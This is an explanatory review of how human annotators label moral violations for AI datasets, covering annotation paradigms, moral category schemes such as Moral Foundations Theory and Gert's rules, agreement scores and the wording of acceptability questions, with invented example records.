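# Human annotation of moral violations for AI datasets: category schemes, answer keys and agreement between annotators

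## What is an annotator of moral violations asked to do?

Annotators label examples that are used to train or test machine-learning systems. When the subject is morality, the examples show people or chatbots doing and saying things, and the labels record the annotator's judgments, such as that a sentence describes a moral violation, that the violation is a betrayal, or that it is fairly serious. Annotators follow written instructions, called an annotation guide, that define the labels. Several annotators generally read each item separately. The people building the dataset then usually use the annotators' answers to make a single label per item, the answer key, which they treat as correct.

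The type of item that annotators judge varies widely between datasets. *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) collected first-person scenarios for a dataset called ETHICS, some one sentence long and others up to six paragraphs. *Social Chemistry 101* (Forbes, Hwang and colleagues, 2020) used 104,000 one-sentence situations from Reddit, short stories and an advice column. In *The Moral Integrity Corpus* (Ziems, Yu and colleagues, 2022), each item is a chatbot's reply to a question. Annotators for *MoralCLIP* (2025) labelled images, and those for *MM-SCALE* (2026) judged an image together with a written scenario.

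Annotators for *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues, 2021) probably had the most unusual task. They read over 400,000 lines of source code from 25 text adventure games and marked the morally significant things a player could do. Reading code lets annotators cover every action but gives them little sense of the scene. In *Aligning to Social Norms and Values in Interactive Narratives* (2022), crowdworkers who saw such actions during play found only 81% of the marked situations morally salient.

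The annotators vary as much as the items do. Many are crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online. Ziems and colleagues used 186 crowdworkers who had each first answered at least six of seven test questions correctly. In *The Moral Foundations Reddit Corpus*, Trager, Ziabari and colleagues (2022) trained undergraduates for two months before they annotated Reddit comments. Annotating the game code required graduate and computer-science students willing to learn the obscure language it was written in.

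Some projects use the finished labels to score a model, by showing it each scenario without the key and counting how often its answers match. Others use them for training. Ziems and colleagues suggest that their labels could train a safety classifier, which flags bad replies, or a penalty model, which lowers a chatbot's reward during training when the chatbot says something objectionable. Labels from one project can also be used in another. In the text-game project, the labels on the code served only to score the game-playing agents, but a classifier trained on crowdworkers' verdicts on two-sentence stories from ETHICS steered those agents away from immoral moves.

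### Three questions that look like one

An annotator can be asked which moral concern a text expresses, whether the act it describes is wrong, or what most people would say about that act. Suppose she reads this invented post: "Letting dogs run around in a cemetery is disgusting." She labels the concern "purity" because the writer is treating a sacred place as defiled. She doesn't think the act is wrong, since the dogs do no harm, but she expects that most people in her town would object. These answers are consistent because the label describes what the post expresses, the verdict is her own view of the act, and her guess about the town is a prediction that a survey could check.

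Trager and colleagues ask annotators to label the moral concerns that a comment's author expresses, whether or not the annotators agree with the author. Their category scheme, the fixed list from which annotators choose, comes from Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological account that sorts moral concerns into a few basic kinds such as care, loyalty and purity. Annotators first mark any of these concerns that the author expresses. If there are none, they look for "thin" morality, a bare judgement such as "he's a good guy" with no particular concern behind it. If that is missing too, they mark the comment as non-moral. They always finish by rating their confidence.

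The difficulty here is interpretation. Moral vocabulary is an unreliable sign, because "fairly" can mean "justly" or just "rather", and *The Moralization Corpus* (2025) likewise warns that a moral word does not by itself make a passage a moral claim. Even when a statement is obviously moral, the concern behind it may be unclear. The guide's example is an author who calls everything going on with abortion "reprehensible". The statement might express a concern for equality if the author supports civil rights, or for purity if the author is a conservative Christian. Annotators are asked to rate their confidence because they have only the text to go on.

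An annotator asked whether an act is wrong makes an acceptability judgement, but "wrong" has more than one meaning. In the text games, Hendrycks and colleagues count an action as immoral if it is bad in some respect, even if something else could outweigh it. Theft gets a severity of 2 out of 3 and attempted theft a 1, whatever the thief's reasons. Under that definition, an annotator should label a theft immoral even if they think it was justified overall.

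Some datasets record an annotator's own judgment separately from their estimate of what other people think. Forbes and colleagues had crowdworkers write rules of thumb about each situation ("It is rude to run a blender at 5am") and then fill in separate fields for how good or bad the action is, how many people would probably agree, how much cultural pressure there is for or against it, and whether it is legal. Workers reported no social pressure around some actions they judged plainly good or bad, and a lot around some they judged morally neutral. Ziems and colleagues similarly asked each annotator to write a rule that bears on a chatbot's reply, say whether the reply agrees with it, estimate what percentage of people worldwide would accept it, and rate how bad it is to break it. Annotators wrote two rules for a reply in which the chatbot claimed to smoke marijuana illegally to relax, "Breaking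 the law is wrong" and "It's okay to try recreational drugs". The format can record that the reply violates the first rule and conforms to the second.

ETHICS does not make clear whether annotators should give their own moral verdict or predict other people's. Its commonsense label marks whether, "according to commonsense moral judgments", the narrator clearly should not have done what he did, and that wording fits either reading. (The other value of the label means "not clearly wrong", which is much weaker than "right".) Hendrycks and colleagues limited the effect of this ambiguity by leaving out divisive topics such as mercy killing and by discarding scenarios on which relabelling workers disagreed. Where nearly everyone condemns an act, a personal verdict and a forecast give the same label. The ambiguity matters when someone extends the method to contested cases or treats the labels as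 evidence of what the annotators themselves believed.

### The annotator's own view, or the guide's rule

An annotator asked "is this wrong?" could answer by their own standard or by one the project sets. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, distinguish two kinds of annotation on this basis. In own-view annotation, which they call descriptive, researchers want each annotator's personal judgement and encourage differences between annotators. In rule-following annotation, which they call prescriptive, the guide sets one standard, and annotators apply it whether or not they share it.

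Own-view labels suit a project that wants to know what people think. Like a fine-grained survey, they show which items divide people and which groups see things differently, and a model can learn from the whole spread of answers. Rule-following labels suit a company that needs a classifier to enforce its content policy consistently. Writing down the rules also lets outsiders read the standard and object to it.

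When annotators are asked for their own views, a handful per item is a very small survey, and reducing their answers to one label discards the range of views the project set out to collect. Asking them to follow rules instead requires someone to write a guide that covers nearly every case and to decide whose standard it uses. Annotators will still fall back on their own judgement wherever the guide has gaps.

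To show the difference, Röttger and colleagues gave the same 200 Twitter posts to three groups of 20 crowdworkers and asked them about hate speech, a subject related to moral violation whose standards are also contested. The first group answered the question "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" and was told to disregard what other people might think. The second group had to say whether the post met the criteria for hate speech, using a detailed guide and setting personal feelings aside. The control group answered the same question as the second but got only a one-sentence definition.

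| Group | Average agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Own view | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Detailed guide | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| One-sentence definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Kappa is an agreement score on which 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Members of the control group were given a definition of hate speech, but they agreed no more than people who were simply giving their opinions. The scores are low partly because the researchers picked only posts on which earlier annotators had split two to one, so 0.20 shouldn't be taken as typical. That choice of posts less easily explains the difference between the groups. The difference shows that people could apply the detailed guide in the same way, but not that the guide was right about hate speech.

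Disagreement therefore means different things in the two kinds of project. When annotators apply a rule, disagreement means that someone made a mistake or the guide was unclear, and the researchers have a problem to fix. When annotators give their own views, disagreement may be what the researchers were looking for, though carelessness can also cause it. If the researchers never chose between the two approaches, they cannot tell what disagreement means, because annotators may have followed the definition, their consciences or a mix of both. Röttger and colleagues call this an "undesirable middle ground". They reviewed eleven English datasets of hate speech and abuse and could not clearly assign two of them to either approach.

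Some moral datasets deliberately ask annotators both to be consistent and to follow their own beliefs. Trager and colleagues trained their students to aim for consistency but also encouraged them not to ignore their own beliefs for the sake of agreement. This is understandable, because the comments were ambiguous and forced unanimity would have been artificial, but it makes any particular disagreement hard to interpret. *D3CODE* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2024) handled a similar tension more cleanly. Its 4,309 annotators in 21 countries rated how offensive online comments were. Half received a definition of extremely offensive language and half used their own notion, so the two sets of answers can be separated.

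*TenetBench* (Anichkov, Vinogradov and colleagues, 2026) uses a strict form of rule-following. It tests whether an AI model's answer conflicts with one named clause of a professional code of ethics, such as a notary's or a psychologist's. A second model does the routine judging, and domain specialists labelled 1,860 elements by hand to check the pipeline and its verdicts. The clause defines what counts as a violation, so the specialists need not agree about ethics in general. The method's coverage is limited because most professional duties concern what people go on to do. Of 745 clauses that a reader examined, a piece of text could break only 155.

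Even when the rule is fixed, annotators' answers depend on exactly what they are asked. *Judging facts, judging norms* (Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues, 2023) tested this with simple invented codes for office clothing, school meals, dogs in apartment buildings and forum comments. Without seeing the rule, some participants said whether each item had the features that the code prohibited (is this dog large?), and the researchers deduced violations from their answers. Others saw the rule and said whether the item broke it. Each code had 2,000 items, and 20 people judged each item in each condition. Although the two methods should have given the same result, people were more likely to report a prohibited feature than to declare a violation, by 15 to 20 percentage points for meals and dogs and by less than 8 for clothing and comments. The researchers suggest that people give the benefit of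 the doubt when a verdict could hurt someone.

Balagopalan and colleagues add that both of Röttger's approaches have annotators judge whether a post *is* hateful rather than whether it breaks a rule. That seems right, and it matters for anyone who plans to collect facts ("the speaker lied") and derive wrongness from them. But breaking a dress code is very different from a moral violation, and forum comments, the setting closest to moral annotation, showed one of the smaller gaps.

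### One item from reading to key

A complete annotation record has more parts than the single label that most users of a dataset see. The following record and its three annotators are invented. The item is "My flatmate read my letters while I was away."

| Field | Annotator A | Annotator B | Annotator C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it describe a moral violation? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Category | Betrayal | Harm | None |
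| Acceptability, 1 (not at all) to 5 (fully) | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Share of people who would call it wrong | 90% | 75% | 90% |
| Explanation | "You have to be able to trust the person you live with." | "Private letters can contain painful things." | "Maybe they'd agreed the flatmate would open the post." |
| Confidence | Very confident | Somewhat confident | Not confident |

To make the answer key, the builders of this imaginary dataset take a majority vote on whether there was a violation, and the result is "yes". The annotators chose three different categories, so a senior annotator chooses betrayal. The acceptability ratings average 2. A model is then trained on, or scored against, the single line "violation, betrayal, 2".

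C says there was no violation but expects 90% of people to call the act wrong. If the two questions were merged, as in the ETHICS wording, C could honestly answer either way. The category field involves a similar unstated choice. A and B named the concern that the flatmate's act offends against. Under the Reddit guide, they would have to name the concern that the narrator expresses, but he reports what happened without expressing anything very definite. "Non-moral, somewhat confident" would be a good answer there, because the guide reserves that middle level of confidence for texts with no moral expression whose author may be implying one.

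Some forms divide these fields more finely than others. Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026), in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, showed annotators pairs of short phrases and asked them to record separately how much worse one option was and what kind of difference it was. They first planned to ask for a single kind per pair, then switched to separate ratings from 0 to 3 for morality, self-interest, etiquette, taste and quality of reasoning. On such a form, reading a flatmate's letters could be rated both immoral and rude. For *NoRA* (2026), which deals with first-person video, annotators list observable facts before they reach any conclusion, and avoid loaded words like "rude" where a plain description will do. They would write "read letters addressed to someone else" rather than "snooped". Davani and colleagues included an option for not understanding the message,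 so a confused annotator does not have to invent an opinion.

The split between A and B may not be anyone's mistake. *Beyond Black-Box Labels* (2026) separates disagreements caused by a vague boundary, which a tighter guide can often fix, from those caused by overlapping categories. Reading someone's letters plausibly both betrays and harms them, but annotators can choose only one category if the form has a single slot.

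C's "no" is legitimate data about a cautious reader in an own-view project, but it could well be an error in a rule-following one. ETHICS, for instance, assumes that the text contains everything relevant, so it counts "I broke into a building" as wrong even though a firefighter might have good reason to do it. Under that rule, C cannot assume an agreement that the sentence doesn't mention. If the guide neither has such a rule nor invites personal views, nobody can tell whether C's answer is an error or a legitimate view. The majority vote drops it from the key in either case.

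## Which categories are violations sorted into?

Annotators A and B called the reading of a flatmate's letters a betrayal and a harm because both words were on their list. With a different list they might have called it a deception, an offence against property or a breach of duty. Most researchers take their category schemes from psychology or moral philosophy, and every scheme leaves some wrongs without an obvious label.

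### Foundations with two poles

Many datasets start from Moral Foundations Theory, which the psychologists Jonathan Haidt and Craig Joseph set out in 2004. They proposed that certain patterns of behaviour prompt quick, intuitive approval or disapproval, and that cultures build these reactions into virtues. The first version had four foundations (care, fairness, authority and purity), and later work added loyalty. To annotate tweets, Hoover, Portillo-Wightman and colleagues gave each of the five foundations a virtue label and a vice label in *Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus* (2020).

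| Foundation | Virtue label | Vice label | Cue words for the vice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care | Care | Harm | harm, war, kill, suffer |
| Fairness | Fairness | Cheating | unfair, unequal, unjust, dishonest |
| Loyalty | Loyalty | Betrayal | betray (in-group), abandon, rebel |
| Authority | Authority | Subversion | rebel, chaos, disorder, betray (your role) |
| Purity | Purity | Degradation | dirty, repulsive, disgusting, revolting |

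Hoover and colleagues use eleven labels, the last of which is "non-moral". They label virtues and violations separately because people often express one without the other. For example, someone can say "We must end suffering" without saying "We must provide kindness and compassion". In their tweets connected with the #MeToo movement, at least half of the annotators found degradation in 941 tweets and purity in only 173. Trager and colleagues merged virtues and violations in their Reddit scheme, so their "care" label covers both a comment that condemns cruelty and one that praises a nurse, which makes the labels much less useful for collecting violations.

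Even a separate vice label, defined as marking a concern that people should *not* do something, can mark a text that celebrates or threatens a violation as well as one that condemns it. The sample entry in the Twitter guide is a tweet whose author wants "to be anarchy" and calls it the only way to be. The correct label is subversion, which the tweet's author favours. One of the examples of care in the Reddit guide is a threat of violence, which the guide explains as a vice. Someone who wants only the texts that condemn violations needs a further question to separate them.

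In 2023 Mohammad Atari and colleagues revised the theory by splitting fairness into equality and proportionality. Equality is the concern that people should be treated equally and end up with equal outcomes. Proportionality is the concern that rewards should match effort, talent or contribution. The two can conflict, since paying everyone the same satisfies equality but violates proportionality if some people work harder.

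Trager and colleagues adopted the revision and illustrated it with tweets whose labels they had changed. A tweet telling police officers to treat everyone equally moved from fairness to equality, and a customer's complaint of fraud by a phone company moved from cheating to disproportionality. Other changes did more than split one category. A news tweet quoting the chant "No justice, no peace" went from non-moral to proportionality, and a tweet about oppression and inequality lost its harm label. No simple rule converts one set of labels into the other, so anyone combining old and new datasets would have to reread the items.

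Trager and colleagues also added the label for thin morality. The term comes from philosophy, where "thin" words such as "good" and "wrong" evaluate something without describing it much, while "thick" words such as "cruel" and "courageous" also describe it. Their guide does not count "Yes I think that's correct" as thin morality, because the speaker is only agreeing with something. Annotators may give a comment several foundations, but they may not combine thin morality with a foundation.

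The extra label, "thin morality", fixes a problem in the Twitter scheme, where an annotator who reads "that was wrong" has to guess at a foundation or label an obviously moral statement non-moral. But thin morality is an imperfect "other" class. The comment "he's a liar" makes a specific accusation of dishonesty, but if an annotator can't find a foundation for honesty, it gets the same label as "he's a bad man".

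### Rules that an act can break

A list of rules suits projects that label acts rather than what authors express. Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*, used one for MoralChoice, a dataset with 687 clear-cut and 680 ambiguous scenarios. Each scenario offers two possible actions. The rules come from the philosopher Bernard Gert's book *Common Morality* (2004), and Scherrer and colleagues divide them into two groups:

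- **Do not harm:** do not kill, do not cause pain, do not disable, do not deprive of freedom, do not deprive of pleasure.
- **Do not violate trust:** do not deceive, do not cheat, do not break your promises, do not break the law, do your duty.

Annotators answer a separate question about each rule, such as "Does the action intentionally deceive someone?", so they can mark one act as breaking several rules. Scherrer and colleagues had each scenario written around a single rule, but they point out that throwing a grenade kills, causes pain and disables. As the questions are worded, death, pain and disability must result "directly" from the action, and a breach of any other rule must be intentional, so someone who forgets a promise has not violated the rule about promises.

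Three annotators labelled each action. All three agreed on 83.21% of the violation labels for clear-cut scenarios and 69.79% for ambiguous ones. Any drop is surprising, because the ambiguity was supposed to lie in what to do. Helping a dying mother end her life clearly results in a death, even if it is hard to decide whether to do it. Perhaps hard choices also tend to involve acts that are hard to classify, such as freezing a gambling friend's bank account for his own good.

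The procedure may also explain part of the drop. For clear-cut scenarios, annotators first said whether the action caused harm or violated trust, and saw the ten questions only if they answered yes. For ambiguous scenarios, they went straight to the ten questions and could also answer "Unsure". Either difference could have lowered agreement, so the 13-percentage-point gap doesn't measure the effect of ambiguity alone.

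Two of the ten rules, those against breaking the law and neglecting a duty, depend on other rules that the list leaves out. To apply them, an annotator has to know which law applies and what the person's job requires, so two annotators in different countries could give different answers that are both correct.

### Theories, values and cooperation

ETHICS divides its examples by normative theory into justice, deontology (the ethics of duty), virtue ethics, utilitarianism and commonsense morality. These categories describe the kind of question, so the same theft could appear in several of them.

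The anthropologist Oliver Scott Curry and colleagues base their categories on the idea that morality exists to help people cooperate. They identify seven kinds of cooperative behaviour: helping family, helping one's group, returning favours, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed resources fairly and respecting other people's property. This scheme separates family and group, which the Twitter guide combines under loyalty. It also gives property its own category and has none for purity.

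The psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory is broader and covers what people want from life. His ten basic values are power, achievement, hedonism, stimulation, self-direction, universalism, benevolence, tradition, conformity and security. A later version divides them into 19. For *ValuesML*, Scharfbillig, Reitis-Münstermann and colleagues (2026) recruited 66 annotators with research experience in values to mark these 19 values in news articles and party manifestos in nine languages. The team preferred Schwartz's theory partly because it has held up in studies across more than 80 countries, while the evidence that the moral foundations apply across cultures is more mixed.

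These annotators also recorded whether a text presented each value as attained or constrained. Scharfbillig and colleagues compare this to the distinction between virtue and vice, but a value can be constrained without anyone doing wrong, as when a flood constrains security or a failed exam constrains achievement. The guidelines also favoured "attained" in ambiguous cases, which is the wrong default for someone looking for violations. The labels seem better suited to their intended purpose, the study of political argument.

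Even expert annotators found the categories hard to apply. Agreement on the 19 values was 0.486 on Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected score like kappa. It rose only to 0.546 when the researchers combined the labels into the ten basic values, so many of the disagreements were between different basic values. For example, one annotator read a passage about finding qualified school-bus drivers as concern for others (a form of universalism), and another read it as concern for the security of society. The scores cover only passages that both annotators had highlighted, at least in large part, so they leave out every case in which one annotator saw a value and the other saw none.

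### How people group violations themselves

The designers of these schemes were mostly theorists, and ordinary people might divide up wrongdoing differently. In *An Empirically-Derived Taxonomy of Moral Concepts*, Landy and Bartels (2017) investigated this with a method from research on how people classify animals. If you learn that robins have some property, you'll more readily expect it of sparrows than of geese, because robins and sparrows seem to be the same sort of bird. Similarly, if people expect someone who jumps queues to also insult their boss, they may see the two acts as the same sort of misdeed.

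Landy and Bartels tested 244 descriptions of behaviour and chose from them seven violations for each of six foundations, the original five plus liberty, a proposed addition that concerns oppression. They matched the foundations on average wrongness so that participants wouldn't simply group the worst acts together. They also included seven acts that broke other norms, mostly of etiquette, and seven non-moral acts such as parasailing. Each of 372 online participants then made 64 judgements, from 0% to 100%, of how likely a person who had done one thing was to do another.

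To build the taxonomy, Landy and Bartels averaged the ratings in both directions for each pair of categories and ran a cluster analysis, which joins the most closely related categories first. Violations of care, fairness, loyalty and authority joined early, together with rudeness. They called this group "propriety", meaning the rules of proper social behaviour. Purity and liberty stayed separate from this group and from each other.

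They then compared this taxonomy with a model inspired by Moral Foundations Theory. The theory's proponents distinguish foundations that protect individuals (care, fairness and liberty) from those that bind groups together (loyalty, authority and purity). If people think this way, they should expect someone who defies authority to be more likely to commit a purity violation than a fairness violation. The propriety taxonomy predicts the reverse.

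Participants' answers favoured the propriety taxonomy 61% of the time when they chose which of two people was more likely to commit a given act, and 74% of the time when they chose which of two acts a given person was more likely to commit. But purity violations are uncommon, and people might rate them as unlikely for anyone. In another study with 367 participants, Landy and Bartels therefore subtracted how likely each act seemed when participants knew nothing about the person.

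The propriety taxonomy still did better than the foundations model, but by a smaller margin. Learning about an earlier violation raised participants' estimates by 9.7 percentage points more when the taxonomy put the two acts in the same group than when it put them in different groups. The difference was 6.3 points for the foundations model. About 62% of participants gave answers closer to the propriety taxonomy. In the final study the figure was 96%, but that study did not correct for how common the acts were.

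Landy and Bartels say their results are probably not a problem for moral foundations theory as its proponents usually state it, so the results don't necessarily mean that the foundations overlap too much to be useful as labels. The theory concerns what people value, and people who value care do tend to value fairness. The participants were instead predicting what other people would do, and someone who sees a queue-jumper as a rule-breaker may expect that person to break many kinds of rules. The rival model, in which people store moral concepts in two groups, was also the researchers' own extrapolation, since the theory doesn't clearly imply it.

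Annotators can also tell apart two violations that they expect the same person to commit. In the first study, acts from the same foundation generally predicted each other better than acts from different foundations did. Authority violations, for instance, scored 68% with each other and at most 57% with any other category. Purity violations were the exception, scoring 36% with each other and 38% with authority violations, though their rarity lowers the first figure. These results are stronger evidence against grouping the foundations into two families than against using them as separate labels.

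A more radical criticism is that all the foundations reduce to harm. The psychologist Kurt Gray and others argue that people find an act wrong when they perceive a victim. On this view, someone who condemns the desecration of a grave sees harm to the dead, the family or society, and "degradation" is another name for that harm. Defenders of the foundations reply that people often condemn an act first and look for a victim afterwards, and that some still condemn it after agreeing that nobody was hurt.

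Critics have also suggested that purity violations look distinctive only because researchers choose such strange examples. Landy and Bartels tested this and found that ratings of how weird an act was closely tracked ratings of how rare it was. After accounting for both, they found that distance in their taxonomy still helped predict people's answers. So strangeness probably isn't the whole explanation, but this doesn't show that purity is independent of harm.

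This dispute matters more when annotators have to say what is wrong with an act than when they record what an author expresses. In the first task, an annotator who agrees with Gray could reasonably mark harm every time. In the second, annotators can separate "that's disgusting" from "that's cruel" even if both reactions have the same psychological cause.

### One label or several

The schemes also differ in how many labels an annotator may give and in what happens to items that fit none.

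| Scheme | Categories | More than one per item? | Virtue and vice | Place for leftovers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoover and colleagues | 10 poles of 5 foundations | Yes | Separate | None |
| Trager and colleagues | 6 foundations | Yes | Merged | Thin morality |
| Scherrer and colleagues | 10 rules | Yes | Violations only | None |
| Scharfbillig and colleagues | 19 values | Yes, but one preferred | Attained or constrained | None |

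Allowing several labels makes sense because the categories overlap even in the written instructions. The Twitter guide lists "rebel" and "betray" as cue words for both betrayal and subversion. It separates the two categories by target, treating betrayal of one's group as a failure of loyalty and betrayal of one's role as a failure of authority, but a soldier who deserts betrays both.

A compromise is to let annotators choose several labels and ask them which is dominant. Hoover and colleagues tried this in some of their work. They report, without figures, that annotators agreed well enough on whether each concern was present but much less on which was dominant, so they recommend asking only about presence. Suppose two annotators both think that reading a flatmate's letters is a betrayal and a harm. If they answer yes or no for each category, they agree completely. If they must name the main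 one, the first may choose betrayal and the second harm, and the data will show complete disagreement even though they read the sentence in the same way. The guide doesn't explain how to weigh betrayal against harm, which they would need to know to choose consistently.

Asking whether each category is present gives annotators more decisions to make, and they may tick every label that seems remotely plausible. Hoover and colleagues ask for "some degree of conservatism" for this reason. Scharfbillig and colleagues let annotators mark several values but told them to pick the most directly expressed one in unclear cases, to improve consistency and prevent over-labelling. They did not try annotation with and without this rule on the same texts, so it is hard to know whether it worked.

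The order of the questions could also matter. Hoover and colleagues recommend coding presence, but their instructions tell annotators to enter the foundation a document seems *most* associated with and then add any others. A tired annotator could easily stop after the first.

### Lying, privacy and prayer

Some common moral subjects fit these schemes badly. Lying is easy to label in MoralChoice, which has a rule against deceiving. The Twitter scheme puts lying under fairness, where "dishonest" is a cue word for cheating. That works for a fraudster, but it is odd for a man who tells his dying mother that his failed business is thriving, because he deceives her without taking an unfair share of anything.

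The revised foundations make lying even harder to place. They replace fairness with two foundations, and the sample words that Trager and colleagues give for these, such as "equal", "deserve" and "favoritism", have nothing to do with honesty. Trager and colleagues also list cheating among the vices of loyalty, although the older scheme used that name for violations of fairness. Landy and Bartels's taxonomy can't settle where lying belongs, because they chose their examples to represent the foundations. They name honesty as an especially strong candidate for a virtue they left out, since other studies have found it central to how people judge moral character.

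None of the schemes has a category for privacy. Under the Twitter labels, reading someone's letters could count as cheating, as well as betrayal or harm, because the guide associates fairness with rights and autonomy. If the flatmate reseals the letters so well that nobody ever finds out, he causes no obvious pain or loss of freedom. Under Gert's rules, annotators could still label the act as breaking the law, neglecting a duty or deceiving someone by hiding what he did. Under Curry's scheme, it might be an offence against property. Annotators could therefore choose different categories even if they agreed entirely about what happened and how bad it was.

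Prayer is difficult to categorize because it is usually not a violation. Hoover and colleagues give it as an example of a hard case, since a mention of prayer may be relevant to purity, but praying for another person's well-being may also express care. Annotators can mark both, but if a tweet says only "praying for everyone in the storm's path", those who mark purity may be treating a conventional expression of sympathy as a concern with the sacred. In MoralChoice, prayer breaks no rule. If someone mocks the person praying, annotators can record the pain this causes, but they have no way to record that the mockery was sacrilegious.

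## How are judgements of acceptability asked for and recorded?

Annotators may agree that someone shouldn't have read his flatmate's letters even if they can't agree whether doing so was a betrayal or a harm. The verdict they record still depends on which moral word the question uses and which answers the form allows.

### Wrong, forbidden or to blame

Malle (2021), in *Moral Judgments*, distinguishes four kinds of judgement that people make about violations. Evaluations can rate anything, including an accident, as good or bad. Norm judgements sort acts into permissible, required and forbidden, usually before anyone has acted. Wrongness judgements concern intentional acts and take the person's reasons into account. Blame is directed at the person and covers accidents too, so it also depends on whether she could and should have prevented the harm.

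Suppose Dana's neighbour asks her for a lift to the station. She is free, but says no because she can't be bothered. He takes the bus, the bus crashes, and he breaks his leg. An annotator could reasonably say that refusing was permissible, since nobody has to give lifts. The same annotator could also say that it was a little wrong, since Dana's reason was selfish, and that Dana isn't to blame for the broken leg, since she couldn't have foreseen it. If the researchers record only one of these answers as "acceptability", they lose the other two.

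People often blame someone for an accident without calling the act wrong. *Mental states* (Kupfer, Fessler and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments in which participants judged unintended harms "not wrong" but still held the person who caused them blameworthy. Participants also judged a failed attempt to hurt someone to be as wrong as a successful one. The label for "I knocked a cyclist off his bike because I didn't see him" could therefore depend on whether annotators are asked about wrongness or blame.

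Asking whether an act is permissible can also give different results from asking whether it is wrong. Malle reports an experiment on the trolley dilemma, in which someone can divert a runaway train away from several people and onto a track where it will kill one. In one group, 65% of participants said diverting the train was permissible. If "wrong" meant "not permissible", about 35% of the participants in another group should have called it wrong, but 49% did.

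Other experiments found that wording had much less effect. O'Hara, Sinnott-Armstrong and Sinnott-Armstrong (2010) had people judge 15 short stories using one of four words. Participants were more willing to call an act "wrong" or "inappropriate" than "forbidden" or "blameworthy", but the effects were small enough that the researchers thought studies with different wordings could fairly be compared. In *It's not right but it's permitted*, Barbosa and Jiménez-Leal (2017) tested seven terms on 660 participants and also found only subtle differences. The act's legality affected judgements most when the word was "impermissible".

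Malle suspects that the design of such studies hid some of the difference. Participants judged acts that someone had already performed and used rating scales for every word, which may have led them to treat permissibility as another name for wrongness. Nobody has run the full comparison needed to settle this. The choice of word probably changes few labels for plain, deliberate misdeeds and is likely to matter more for accidents, dilemmas and lapses like Dana's.

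Another risk is asking a question that doesn't fit the case, because people will answer it anyway. When researchers ask how "permissible" an accident was, for example, participants may judge blame instead, and their answers will be wrongly recorded as judgements of permissibility.

### Yes or no

Binary labels are quick to collect and easy to count, but a yes-or-no question seems more natural for asking whether an act is permissible than whether it is bad. In a billion-word collection of American English, Malle found "bad" 216 times as often in phrases of degree, such as "how bad" or "pretty bad", as in all-or-nothing uses. For "permissible" and similar words, the ratio was between 0.2 and 1.5.

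A binary label gives a white lie and a murder the same value if the annotator thinks both are wrong. It also doesn't record how bad an act must be before the annotator calls it wrong. Two people may have the same opinion of a white lie but label it differently because one calls anything less than ideal "wrong" and the other uses the word only for serious misconduct.

The wording of the options can move that line for everyone. Suppose ten annotators read about a man who cancels dinner with a friend at the last minute because he would rather watch television. Four think this is clearly wrong, three think it is probably wrong, and three think it is fine. If they are asked "Was this clearly wrong?", roughly the question used for the commonsense items in ETHICS, six say no. If they are asked "Was this acceptable?", seven say no.

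The majority label is "not clearly wrong" in one dataset and "not acceptable" in the other, although the annotators hold the same opinions in both. Anyone who trains a model on the first dataset and treats "not clearly wrong" as "acceptable" is counting three doubtful people as approving. Survey researchers have seen a similar effect, in which people are reluctant to say that something should be forbidden but will readily say that it should not be allowed.

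### Ratings on a scale

A five-point scale can separate a white lie from a murder, but its midpoint is ambiguous. An annotator might choose 3 because the act is morally neutral, because it is good in one way and bad in another, because the answer depends on missing facts, or because she doesn't know. Averaging adds to the ambiguity, since three annotators who all choose 3 produce the same average as three who choose 1, 3 and 5.

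*MM-SCALE* collects graded ratings on a large scale, using images paired with written scenarios. Its builders took everyday situations from an existing collection of social norms and used image generators to draw the settings. Annotators saw an image with three to five possible actions and rated how morally acceptable each action was, from 1 (very unacceptable) to 5 (very acceptable), with no labels on the points in between. They also recorded whether the image, the text or both had influenced them most.

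Three crowdworkers from the United States or Britain, paid about $12 an hour, rated each action. The interface compared their ratings with a model's and asked them to confirm any that differed by a point or more. It asked for confirmation in 24% of scenarios, and annotators changed their rating in 6.9% of those cases. The first version, from February 2026, had 32,212 scenarios, and a later revision has 21,977.

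Some of the published ratings are puzzling. In one scene, fetching someone water scored 3 while being grateful scored 5. In another, about safety in the dark, bringing a flashlight scored 2, the same as going outside when it is too dark. The annotators probably had no good way to say that an action was not a moral matter, since it is hard to believe that people find carrying a flashlight morally unacceptable. The builders instead see a tension between caution and personal freedom in the flashlight scene.

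The grades still held information that binary labels would have lost. The builders trained some models on the order in which annotators ranked the actions in each image, and others on binary labels that counted any average of 2.5 or below as unsafe. The first group matched the annotators' rankings better, scoring 0.68 against 0.55 on Kendall's tau, where 1 means identical order. Part of this advantage comes from the test, which measured ranking, and only the first group was trained to rank. But the cut-off also discards a lot of information. Ratings of 2, 2 and 3 average 2.33, so the action counts as unsafe, but if one annotator raises a rating by one point, the average becomes 2.67 and the action counts as safe.

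One person's ratings only partly predict these rankings. When the average ratings of two actions in the same image differed by at least one point, a human rater whose ratings were excluded from the average put the actions in the same order 71.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

The first version also reported that 68% of judgements changed after annotators saw the image. This figure came from comparing the new ratings with text-only labels from the older collection, so the answer format and the source of the judgements changed along with the image. In the paper's own breakdown, ratings changed in about 82% of cases whether annotators credited the image, the text or both, and the image can hardly explain changes in judgements that people say they based on the text. The revised version uses these shifts only as description. A fairer test would have the same people rate the same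 sentences with and without the image.

Ratings also depend on what the annotator is comparing the act with. *How to show that a cruel prank is worse* (2026) reports nine experiments in which a humiliating prank received immorality ratings as high as those for a war crime involving murder, or higher. Presumably participants compared the prank with other pranks and the crime with other atrocities. The absurd results disappeared with magnitude estimation, in which participants judge each act against an explicit benchmark. For example, they might be told that stealing a wallet counts as 10 and then asked to give another act a number.

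When ratings are collected in batches, an annotator's rating of an act may depend on the other acts in the batch. An annotator who has just read about several murders may rate shoplifting 4 out of 5 for acceptability, while one who has been reading about queue-jumping may rate it 1. Fixed reference examples in the annotation guide would give both annotators the same benchmark.

### Comparisons and votes

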